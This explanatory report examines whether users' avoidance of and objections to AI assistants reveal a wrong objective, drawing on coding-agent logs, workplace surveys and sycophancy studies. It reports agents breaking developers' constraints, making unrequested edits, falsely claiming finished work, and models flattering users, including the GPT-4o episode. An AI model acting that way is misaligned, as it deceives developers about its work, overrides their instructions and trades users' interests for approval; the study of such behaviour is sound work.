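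A developer may delete an agent's code without rejecting it. For example, an agent may write a short script to track down a bug, and the developer has no reason to keep the script once the bug is fixed. But few of the deleted lines had just been moved elsewhere. In 92 of the 100 deletions the researchers checked by hand, the code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

Other gaps make the survival figure too high. If a developer abandons everything the agent did, the session never reaches the public record, and Baumann and colleagues calculate how far such sessions could lower their estimates of success. The figure also leaves out sessions in which a human wrote all the committed code, a group that would include any recorded session where the developer threw away all of the agent's code.

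These results come from the September 2026 version. Papers that cite the first release, from April 2026, report that only 44% of agent-written code survives. The two versions describe different mixtures of developers and agents, so the increase doesn't show that agents improved by that much in five months. Between versions, the number of projects more than tripled, and the share of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 85% to 69%.

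Even within one version, higher survival may not mean better code. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, which Baumann and colleagues call "vibe coding", 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% when human and agent both contributed. The researchers warn that this difference may reflect better-targeted code or less scrutiny from the developer. Their automated security scan gives some support to the second explanation, since it found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in shared ones. The scan is a rough measure, because a third of its findings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside components. Still, a company that rewards a model for edits that users keep, as the code-editor company Cursor has done, needs to know which explanation is right.

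### How often developers object

In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In one case the developer had asked for a change to a README file, the agent started running installation commands, and the developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Developers objected in a message after the agent had finished in another 45.7% of turns. Together, these forms of pushback appeared in about half of all turns. (Papers citing the April release give 41% for the later objections and 5% for interruptions.)

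The 45.7% depends heavily on what counts as an objection. A small language model labelled the messages under instructions to count a change of requirements as a correction. One of the examples is "on second thought, skip the tests", which a developer could write without objecting to the agent's work. Its labels also matched those of human experts on whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 cases. If all the errors went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 67%, although some of them probably cancel out.

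Pushback also varies with the kind of work. It was most common, at 74%, in two groups of requests, one of which was user interface work. A developer can easily see that a button is in the wrong place, and layout is partly a matter of taste. An agent that does a lot of interface work will get more objections than an equally good one that mostly explains existing code.

Tang and colleagues applied a stricter standard to 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The other 5,785 came from an early version of SWE-chat, so the evidence is not independent of the figures above. They had GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection may make sense only in light of an earlier instruction, and required it to quote the messages that showed each breakdown.

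The first pass produced 29,896 candidate episodes. In a second pass, the model judged whether the quotations supported each claim and kept 16,118 episodes (54%). Two experts then reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. They also read 30 sessions to see what the process had missed, and gave it an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness. When the researchers removed the list of typical errors from the second pass, the model kept many more episodes, and 27 of the 30 extra ones they examined were false.

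But the second pass also removed some possible evidence of avoidance. It rejected about 5,300 candidates in which the model had flagged the agent for misreading the developer, doing something unrequested or working in the wrong style, but the developer had not objected. Many of these flags probably reflected the model's own standard of good behaviour. Others may have marked real faults that the developer tolerated or fixed by hand, but the chat doesn't show how many.

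Tang and colleagues found about one episode for every 20 user messages in command-line sessions, while Baumann and colleagues counted nearly one message in two as pushback. The rates differ partly because a single episode can include several objections. A company comparing its own agent with either figure would need to use that study's definition.

### Which objections point to a wrong objective

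Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes by what went wrong. An episode can appear in more than one row of the table. The last column gives a judgment of whether a more capable agent with the same aim would stop behaving this way.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Trend in share | Would greater ability fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38% | Rising | Uncertain |
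| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Unclear | Usually |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Rising | Uncertain |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Falling | Yes |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% | Falling | Yes |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | Falling | Uncertain |
| Ran commands incorrectly | 3% | No clear change | Yes |

Some of these are plainly failures of skill. In one session, the agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell, a Windows command-line program, did not accept. A more able agent with the same aim would have noticed which program it was using. Most misreadings also look like failures of skill. For example, a developer asked for "pagination" on a web page, but the agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer asked how to get to the next page. In 44% of the misreadings, the request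 had left an important detail open.

Broken constraints are harder to classify. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of them to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction, but they use this label for cases that fit no other, so it describes the failure without explaining it. In another 5%, the agent followed its default habits over the developer's instructions. For example, some agents added checks on already valid data when developers had asked for a minimal script. These cases are good candidates for a wrong objective, because if an agent aims to write code that looks thorough, greater ability will help it think of more checks to add. They account for only 2.4% of all episodes.

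An agent that does more than it was asked may have misunderstood the request or may be pursuing the wrong goal. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format instead of answering. The developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), an observational study of developers working with an agent, reports that the agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that had not asked for code changes. An agent might make such changes because it cannot tell a question from an instruction, or because its training rewarded finished edits. The participants rejected only 10% of the agent's code changes and preferred to ask for improvements, so a count of rejections would have made the agent's work look much more welcome than it was.

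False reports about finished work raise the same worry as ChatGPT's false promises to work in the background. A developer asked an agent to check item by item that a task was complete. The agent replied that all ten parts were done, but the developer immediately hit an error because a database column did not exist. The agent may have checked badly, or it may have been trying to make the work look finished, in which case making it more capable would not help. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause from the log in almost half of the episodes involving false reports.

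Estimates of how often this happens also vary with the definition. Tang and colleagues found about 18 inaccurate reports for every 100 sessions. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI research organisation Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The samples differ too, but the size of the gap suggests that the estimates depend a lot on how researchers distinguish overselling from being mistaken.

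Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per user message fell, but a growing share of them involved broken constraints or inaccurate reports. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and claims of completion because it is harder to measure whether an agent obeys a developer's constraints and reports its work honestly. If so, agents are improving at an objective that differs slightly from what developers want.

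The trend is weaker evidence for this than it appears because, as with the tone problems in GPT-5, a larger share need not mean more cases. If episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages while the share involving broken constraints rose from 30% to 40%, broken constraints would have fallen from 3 to 2 per 100 messages. Part of the overall fall in episodes may be due to the growing use of agents on the command line, where episodes per message were less than half as common as in code editors. The share involving broken constraints still rose in both settings. The share involving inaccurate reports also rose in both, but neither increase in inaccurate reports was statistically significant.

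Tang and colleagues also found that broken constraints and faulty code appeared in the same session less often than chance would predict, which they take as further evidence that obedience and technical skill are separate. But broken constraints were much more common on the command line, and faulty code in editors. Pooling the two settings would produce some of this pattern even if the two faults were unrelated within each setting.

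### Reactions that never reach the chat

Tang and colleagues count only visible objections, so their data leave out silent repairs, which they note are more common for some problems than others. A developer can fix a small bug in the editor within seconds, but if the agent keeps committing code without permission, the developer has to tell it to stop.

Suppose an agent breaks 100 constraints and writes 100 small bugs, and developers complain in the chat about 80 of the broken constraints and 30 of the bugs. Broken constraints would make up 73% of the visible episodes, even though the two faults were equally common. Uneven complaints like these could account for some of the difference between the 38% and the 18% in the table. They could also account for the trend, if developers changed which faults they mention.

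Google's records suggest how much a chat log might miss. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) studied a feature in Google's code editor that changes code on request, and found that consecutive requests can be a sign that a developer is struggling. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) cites, for comparison, usage logs from the same feature, in which developers who had accepted a change edited the code directly 62% of the time and sent another request 12% of the time. A log of requests alone would therefore have captured only about one in six of these reactions.

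Not every direct edit is a complaint. Liang and colleagues gathered 53,614 edits by 1,141 developers to code written by an AI autocomplete tool. Just over half of the edits changed what the code did, for instance by adding a new function, and many of these may have been the next step in the developer's work. Only 9% of the edits removed the AI's code. But although developers had accepted all of the completions, they abandoned 31% of them within the first 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion.

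Agents write much longer passages than autocomplete does, and the SWE-chat figures suggest that developers handle them differently. Developers overwrote only about 3% of the agents' lines by hand but deleted ten times as many. They may discard a whole passage because of one fault in it, and the deletion then shows that something was wrong but gives less indication of what.

Small repairs are informative only if someone can work out their purpose. Liang and colleagues gave language models a piece of AI-written code and the developer's first edit to it, and asked them to predict the final version. Even the strongest models had difficulty with this. They changed too much and often reversed the developer's edit. A training system that misread unexplained edits this way would learn the opposite of what the developer wanted.

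### Why experienced users interrupt more

A rise in visible objections can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. By default the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

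The two trends fit together because users who approve each action can refuse the next one and have little need to interrupt, while users who have approved everything in advance can object only by interrupting. The shift to automatic approval could explain the whole increase if people interrupted in 1% of turns when approving step by step and in 21% when approving automatically, assuming sessions of equal length. Such a large difference seems unlikely, so other causes probably contribute. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks and have a better sense of when to step in.

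Declining satisfaction is a less likely cause, because attrition should leave the people who reach 750 sessions more satisfied than newcomers.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and published the most common ones.

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
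| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons, together 19% of interruptions, need not involve any fault in the agent. The largest group includes both errors by the agent and cases where the user had left out facts. Only the second reason is mainly a complaint, and slowness is unrelated to the agent's objective. Claude made these judgements itself, and Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying sessions for privacy reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

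The timing of interruptions also suggests that many are routine steering. Claude Code can write a plan before it changes any code. In SWE-chat, finishing a plan was the agent's last recorded action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it made up only 0.1% of all actions. A developer who stops the agent at this point has read the plan and wants something different, and little work is lost. An agent that presented its plans more clearly might be interrupted at this point more often.

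Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions can become rarer because the agent improves or more common because its users gain experience, so a company that tracks only the total could confuse the two effects.

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to work with the same web-browsing agent on ten tasks that were the same for everyone and ten of their own choosing. One group never intervened. Another usually stepped in late and finished the task themselves, a third took control often, and a fourth made brief corrections and handed control back. Because the agent and many of the tasks were the same, these differences are more informative about the participants than about the agent's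 objective.

A lack of intervention is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face many permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the log, such a user looks the same as someone who checked and accepted every action. Switching to automatic approval may then reflect boredom with the prompts as much as trust in the agent.

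### Predicting when a user will object

Objections may not follow closely from what an agent does, since models predicted them poorly in a test by Guo and colleagues. In their web-browsing data, people intervened at roughly one step in seven. Their best model, trained on these sessions, reached an F1 score of 0.30 for interventions, compared with the 0.26 that a program would get by predicting an intervention at every step. The training data were limited to about 1,250 steps, and the general-purpose models they compared were from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems may do better.

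Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, had an easier task in one respect, because they already knew how each user had reacted. They took 89 recorded coding sessions, most of them from collections that draw on SWE-chat. For each session, language models listed what the user had wanted, what would satisfy them and what had prompted each request. A simulated user then worked from this list so that it could respond to a new agent that took a different approach.

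When given the real conversation up to a certain point, the simulator wrote a next reply that scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to what the user had actually written. That score is the average of a rating for content, which was 49.5, and one for style. In 52% of the replays analysed, the simulator also asked for work that the real user had never requested.

A further experiment tested whether the simulated user would object to the same actions as the real user. The researchers reran each session with two agents, one that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and one that avoided them. They scored each run by how many of the user's goals the agent met, with a penalty if the simulated user had to send more messages than the real one. The agent that avoided the unwelcome actions scored higher in 52 sessions, lower in 23 and the same in 14, a win rate of 66.3% with ties counted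 as half. With three other simulators, the win rate was between 51% and 56%, which is not clearly better than chance.

So a model that has studied a user's objections can reproduce them well enough to tell a better agent from a worse one somewhat more than half the time. This is a much weaker ability than predicting what an unfamiliar user will object to. In a separate study, 16 people replayed their own sessions and said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

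Kim and colleagues also assume that users accepted whatever they did not object to, and acknowledge that this ignores unspoken dissatisfaction. If a developer quietly fixed the same careless error after every turn, the simulated version of that developer would have no basis for objecting to it. A new agent that made the same error would lose no points unless the error also interfered with one of the listed goals.

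## Reasons for avoidance that have nothing to do with the objective

Coding-agent logs mostly record reactions to something the agent did. But people also avoid assistants because of one memorable mistake, a rule at work, a price rise or a news story. A developer who treats all avoidance as evidence that the assistant has the wrong aims will raise many false alarms. Researchers have measured several of these reasons, though headlines greatly overstate what some of the best-known figures show.

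### Distrust after a visible error

People sometimes abandon a machine that performs better than they do, especially after watching it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated this in five experiments with almost 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done compared with their classmates, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

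The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Over 15 practice rounds, one group saw how accurate the model was, another saw how accurate their own predictions were, and a third saw both. The fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own in ten more rounds, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

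People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Those who saw both the model's and the human's results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them, across the five experiments, saw it beat the human. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the business school task, and almost twice as large in a task that involved ranking American states by number of airline passengers.

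Participants seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. They lost confidence in the model after seeing it err, but usually stayed confident in themselves after seeing their own larger errors. They also expected far too much of the model. Before seeing any results, people in one airline experiment thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly.

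A wrong objective cannot explain any of this, because the researchers paid participants for accurate predictions and the model was built to make them.

The sums at stake were small, however. In the first experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model and $1.38 using their own predictions, so choosing their own cost them about 40 cents. In one of the four experiments that compared groups, the drop was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model outperform human predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues also note that some participants rejected a model they had never seen err, and others kept using a model after seeing it err.

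Later research has found limits to the effect. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, it disappeared as participants saw the AI make smaller errors or the human make larger ones. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If one person judged an AI and another judged a human doing the same thing, the AI would get the better rating roughly 44% of the time. The paper argues that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

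People may also avoid an assistant because of the task. An analysis of more than 160 studies, described by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not call for personal treatment. Co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people avoid AI if either condition is not met. Someone might therefore refuse to discuss a bereavement with a chatbot that they happily use for spreadsheets, even if it would handle both well.

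Distrust after an error can also be reasonable. Fortune (2026) interviewed a lawyer who tried AI for legal research and found that even tools designed for lawyers made things up. She worried that judges would punish other lawyers for citing cases that did not exist. Nobody has measured whether she makes fewer mistakes without AI, so we cannot tell whether she is overreacting. Either way, her complaint is about the tools' ability rather than their objective.

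Giving users some control can win them back. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), found that people will use algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. A slight adjustment could not repair a model with the wrong objective, so if people return once they can make one, something else had probably put them off.

### Refusal and unapproved tools at work

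According to the headline of *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article from April, 80% of white-collar workers "outright refuse" to adopt AI when their employers tell them to. In the previous 30 days, 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools and done the work by hand, and another 33% had not used AI at all. The headline figure comes from adding these two groups, which total 87%, described in the article as roughly eight in ten.

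Both figures come from a survey by WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP. WalkMe sells software that guides employees through workplace applications, so it benefits if employers believe their staff are not using the tools bought for them. According to WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026), a research agency questioned 2,050 office and hybrid workers and 1,700 senior leaders online, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

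The report does not include the questionnaire, but WalkMe's press release, *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), says that the 54% had bypassed AI tools "at least once", so the figure could include someone who used an assistant every day but wrote a single email without it. The full report describes what seems to be the same group as people who abandoned their "enterprise tools", which could include software without AI. It says that a third of them, or about 18% of all workers, did this repeatedly.

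Most of the supposed refusers must have been regular users of AI. WalkMe also reports that over half of workers used AI at least weekly. If 54% bypassed it and a separate 33% did not use it, only 13% used it without ever bypassing it. So at least 37% of workers both used AI weekly and bypassed it, which is about two-thirds of those who bypassed it.

The remaining 33% are not refusing either. WalkMe's report describes these workers as "not resisting" and says nobody has reached them yet, and Lichtenberg's article repeats this near the end. People who have never tried an assistant cannot be reacting to its objective, so their absence is almost no evidence about that objective. But WalkMe itself also describes its findings as "outright rejection", so Fortune did not invent the talk of refusal.

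Lichtenberg attributes the avoidance to fear of what happens if AI works too well, but the reasons in WalkMe's report are more mundane. About 37% of workers skipped AI because using it interrupted their work and meant moving data by hand. Among those who had abandoned approved tools, 30% said the tool did not understand their task and 29% said they lacked guidance.

Gallup polling suggests that fear of being replaced plays a smaller role. Semafor's *Why your employees aren’t using AI* reports that some non-users in a Gallup survey mentioned this fear. But according to Gallup, frequent users of AI are twice as likely as other workers to fear losing their jobs to it. This doesn't rule out that fear deters some workers, because frequent users tend to have desk jobs, where AI can do more of the work. But it makes fear a poor explanation for why some workers use AI less than others.

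Many workers who avoid their employer's assistant are using a different one. In WalkMe's survey, 45% of workers had used unapproved AI tools in the past 30 days, which is about two-thirds of the 67% who used AI at all. The figure is approximate because 34% of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved, so they could not reliably say whether they had used an unapproved one.

A company that sees only its own logs would record many employees who use unapproved AI tools as avoiding AI. They may use those tools because the approved one is slow, lacks a feature or cannot open their files. But unapproved use can also reveal a conflict between the assistant's objective and its users' interests. If the assistant favours the company's own products, for example, staff might consult an outside chatbot only when comparing suppliers. Knowing which tasks people take to other tools would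 help distinguish these cases.

Workers may not report their AI use honestly. In a separate 2026 survey, WalkMe found that 33% of employees had pretended to be more skilled with AI than they were, and 32.5% had passed off AI-generated work as their own. Workers who exaggerate their skill could overreport their use, while those who hide AI's part in their work could underreport it.

### Habit, privacy, rules and needs already met

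Gallup asked a larger and more representative group why they did not use AI. In February 2026, it surveyed 23,717 American employees from a panel it recruits by random sampling. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports the reasons given by people whose employers made AI tools available. Respondents could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Do not use AI | Use it infrequently |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
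| Data privacy, security and compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Habit is the most common reason non-users give, and also the vaguest. A bookkeeper who has never opened the assistant might choose that answer, but so might the woman who turned off suggestions for her funding applications. She prefers to keep working as she does now because she tried the alternative. Researchers would need to ask about past use before treating the two answers as the same.

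Privacy worries depend more on the document than on the quality of the assistant. A lawyer may use it to summarise a published judgment but not a client's letter. Gallup's category also includes security and compliance, so it covers people who would use the assistant if their employer allowed it. Clear rules seem to increase use. Where AI was available, 68% of employees who strongly agreed that their organisation had clear AI policies used it at least a few times a week, compared with 47% of other employees. Organisations with clear policies probably differ in other ways, so the policies may not explain the whole gap.

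Yet people who worry about confidentiality do not always act on that worry. In WalkMe's survey, 36% reported using unapproved tools with confidential company, customer or employee data, although the two surveys used different questions and respondents.

The 39% who saw no use for AI may be right. Kemp points out that today's generative AI is less relevant to some occupations than to others. Even people who value an assistant may not need it at a given moment, like the writers who ignored most of its suggestions because they already knew what came next.

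Ethical opposition is different because it may concern a system's purpose. But Gallup asked about using AI in general, not about a particular assistant. Someone who objects to the electricity AI uses or the books companies trained it on would object equally to an assistant that did exactly what she wanted.

### How much non-use is normal

Before treating avoidance as a warning, a developer needs to know how many people would not be using the assistant anyway. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 16% of American employees used AI daily in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. The other 47% used it less often or not at all. Only 49% said their organisation had adopted AI, so much of this non-use may come from people whose employer had not given them an AI tool.

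Use is growing, so older baselines are unreliable. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* put the February figures at 13% daily and 50% at least a few times a year. The industry matters even more. In August, 44% of technology workers and 29% of finance workers used AI daily, but the share in seven other industries was between 8% and 17%. Daily use by a quarter of staff would be unusually good for a hospital but disappointing for a software company.

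Even regular users do most of their work without AI. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a different national survey, in which 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026. It accounted for 6.3% of all working hours. If users and non-users worked similar hours, users spent about 14% of their working time with it. An employee who completes six tasks in seven without AI is therefore fairly typical.

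People use assistants more for some tasks than for others. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, November 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. If people use an assistant to draft reports but not to settle disagreements with colleagues, this may just be how people use AI in general. Avoiding an assistant for a particular task is suspicious only if people avoid it more than they avoid comparable assistants for the same task.

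The comparison group should also have access to AI tools. Where employers provide them, 46% of employees who do not manage people or projects use AI at least a few times a week, so 54% do not. Suppose the 54% would rise to 80% if the assistant had a wrong objective. One employee's failure to use the assistant regularly would then have a likelihood ratio of 80/54, or about 1.5, which would raise a developer's estimate of the chance that the objective was wrong from 10% to 14%. The 80% is invented, and the 54% may include people whose assistants have the wrong objective, but the example shows that one person's non-use is weak evidence when so many others don't use AI regularly either.

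### Boycotts and price rises

People sometimes leave an assistant because of something the company did outside the product, and the developer can then rule out the product as the trigger. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to provide its AI to the Pentagon for classified work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI would effectively replace its rival Anthropic, whose stand against the government had won public support. Anthropic's assistant Claude then became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States.

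*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates mobile app use, and reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. One-star reviews in Apple's app store rose by 775% the same day. Neither account mentions any change to the app that weekend.

From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls of ChatGPT averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. If the usual number of people were still leaving for the usual reasons, about two-thirds of these uninstalls were extra. An engineer who took every one as a judgement of ChatGPT's answers would have been wrong about most of them.

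The boycott was also smaller than it looks from the percentages. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday, but many people presumably use it less at weekends, and the number was only 2% lower than the week before. Uninstalls can multiply without much effect on the total number of users if very few people uninstall the app on a normal day. Lee gives only percentage changes, so the number of people who left is unknown.

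Some of those who left may already have had complaints about ChatGPT and acted on them because of the news. OpenAI could check whether they had been using it less, or giving up on particular tasks, in the weeks before. Others may have reasoned that a company willing to work with the military would build an assistant that did not serve its users. That suspicion is about the objective, but it is not evidence from the assistant's behaviour. Claude's gain in users also did not show that its answers had improved.

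A price rise can also make users leave suddenly, even if the assistant has not changed. Kemp's article on holdouts does not list price among the reasons for not using AI, presumably because employers pay for the tools, but price matters to people who buy their own subscriptions. Like the privacy benefit in the earlier worked example, a price rise gives users of good and bad assistants the same extra reason to leave, so their leaving is weaker evidence that the assistant is bad.

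### Telling these reasons apart

For each explanation, the table gives one observation that would help distinguish it from a wrong objective. These comparisons apply once the developer has accounted for the tasks that people avoid doing with any AI. Several causes can operate at once, and experiments can test for these observations more reliably than logs can.

| Explanation | If this is the reason | If the objective is wrong |
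|---|---|---|
| Distrust after a visible error | People who saw the error leave, while similar people who did not see it stay | People also leave after answers without errors |
| Fear of replacement | People avoid the assistant at work but use it for similar tasks at home | They avoid it for those tasks in both places |
| Awkward fit with other software | Use rises once the assistant can open the files itself | Better access to files makes little difference |
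| Employer rules | Use changes when a rule takes effect, and only among the staff it covers | People avoid the same tasks under either rule |
| Objection to the company | Departures start on the day of the news and affect every feature | People give up particular tasks, whatever is in the news |
| Price | People cancel after a price rise but do the same tasks with the free version | They avoid those tasks in the free version too |
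| Privacy | People use the assistant with public documents but not confidential ones | They avoid it with both |
| Habit | New employees use it more than long-serving colleagues in the same job | New employees try it and then stop |
| Need already met | Use returns when the next project begins | Use stays low during the next project |

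## Evidence that people stay with assistants that fail them

When people leave an assistant because of its price or their employer's rules, its developer may wrongly conclude that it is misaligned. Developers can also overlook an assistant that works against its users, because those users keep using it and often like it. Researchers can't find these cases by looking for avoidance, so they have to judge the assistant's behaviour, or its effect on people, separately from how users react.

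### Flattery

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they like to hear at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 language models, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

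The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the first version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

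Nobody checked who had been right in these real conflicts, so some of the flattered users may have deserved the support. This is less of a problem in the two other experiments, where about 1,600 people imagined themselves in disputes in which forum readers had already judged them to be in the wrong. Flattering answers again made people feel more in the right and more inclined to use the assistant again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

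The preference for flattery may look stronger than it is because the alternative version in the live experiment was harsh. Its instructions, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) quote in a preprint with the same title, were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would avoid an adviser who condemned them whatever they had done, and we can infer little from that about how they would react to fair criticism. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and they found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

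In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to briefly discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version of GPT-4o, without saying which was which. They made the neutral version by having the model remove any validating language from its own drafts. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, well above the 33.3% expected by chance. These participants tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

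Each participant rejected two of the three versions, for 1,000 rejections in total, and only about 23% of those were of the sycophantic version. A developer who took rejection as a sign of a fault would therefore have investigated the other two first. But 45% of participants chose one of those two, so the preference for flattery is far from universal.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. They asked most participants to have 12 conversations with one of the three versions, while a control group had none. They chose topics where the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical support could do harm. People with the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, and said they were more likely to act on its advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined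 to take personal problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

About 16% of the people assigned to a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions. This share did not differ significantly between the three versions, so dropout rates could not be used to identify which version was flattering its users. The $10 bonus participants earned for finishing probably explains part of this.

The trial is weaker evidence that flattery harms people. Participants who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral version. The difference is small, and the sycophantic group spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more than a neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues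 asked different questions, so their results do not directly contradict these, but some of the harm they found may have come from comparing flattery with condemnation.

GPT-4o produced the flattering answers about the imagined disputes on its own, but in the live conversations the researchers deliberately gave the sycophantic version a wrong objective. A more capable model with the same instructions would presumably flatter more convincingly, giving users even less reason to leave.

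### The protests over GPT-4o

Something similar happened outside the laboratory in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 15 months. In its launch post, quoted by Dataconomy, OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. The visible dissatisfaction was with the less flattering model.

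The protesters gave many reasons for wanting GPT-4o, and it would be unfair to conclude that they simply wanted flattery. An update in April 2025 had made the model much more sycophantic, but OpenAI began withdrawing that update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), so the protesters were asking for a different version.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, read 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person who called it "my partner in my creative business" said that losing it without notice was a serious blow. Others had named the model and wrote about it as a friend who had died. Some people who had paid to choose between models objected mainly to losing that choice.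 Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but no more likely to use the language of grief.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from the period up to March 2026. A language model sorted by reason the 22,879 posts that explicitly said why the user wanted to keep GPT-4o or opposed the changes. A post could count towards two reasons.

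| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11% |

Several of these reasons are unrelated to whether GPT-4o flattered people. A writer who had spent months learning how to get good drafts from it lost the benefit of that effort when the model disappeared. Some users also thought GPT-5 performed worse. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English comments, quotes one person who found that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

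Someone who is lonely or anxious may also benefit from a kind reply even if it contains no advice, so a colder model that is equally accurate gives that person less. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and flattery separately. A warm, informal tone had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that a developer could keep the warm tone and remove the unwarranted agreement.

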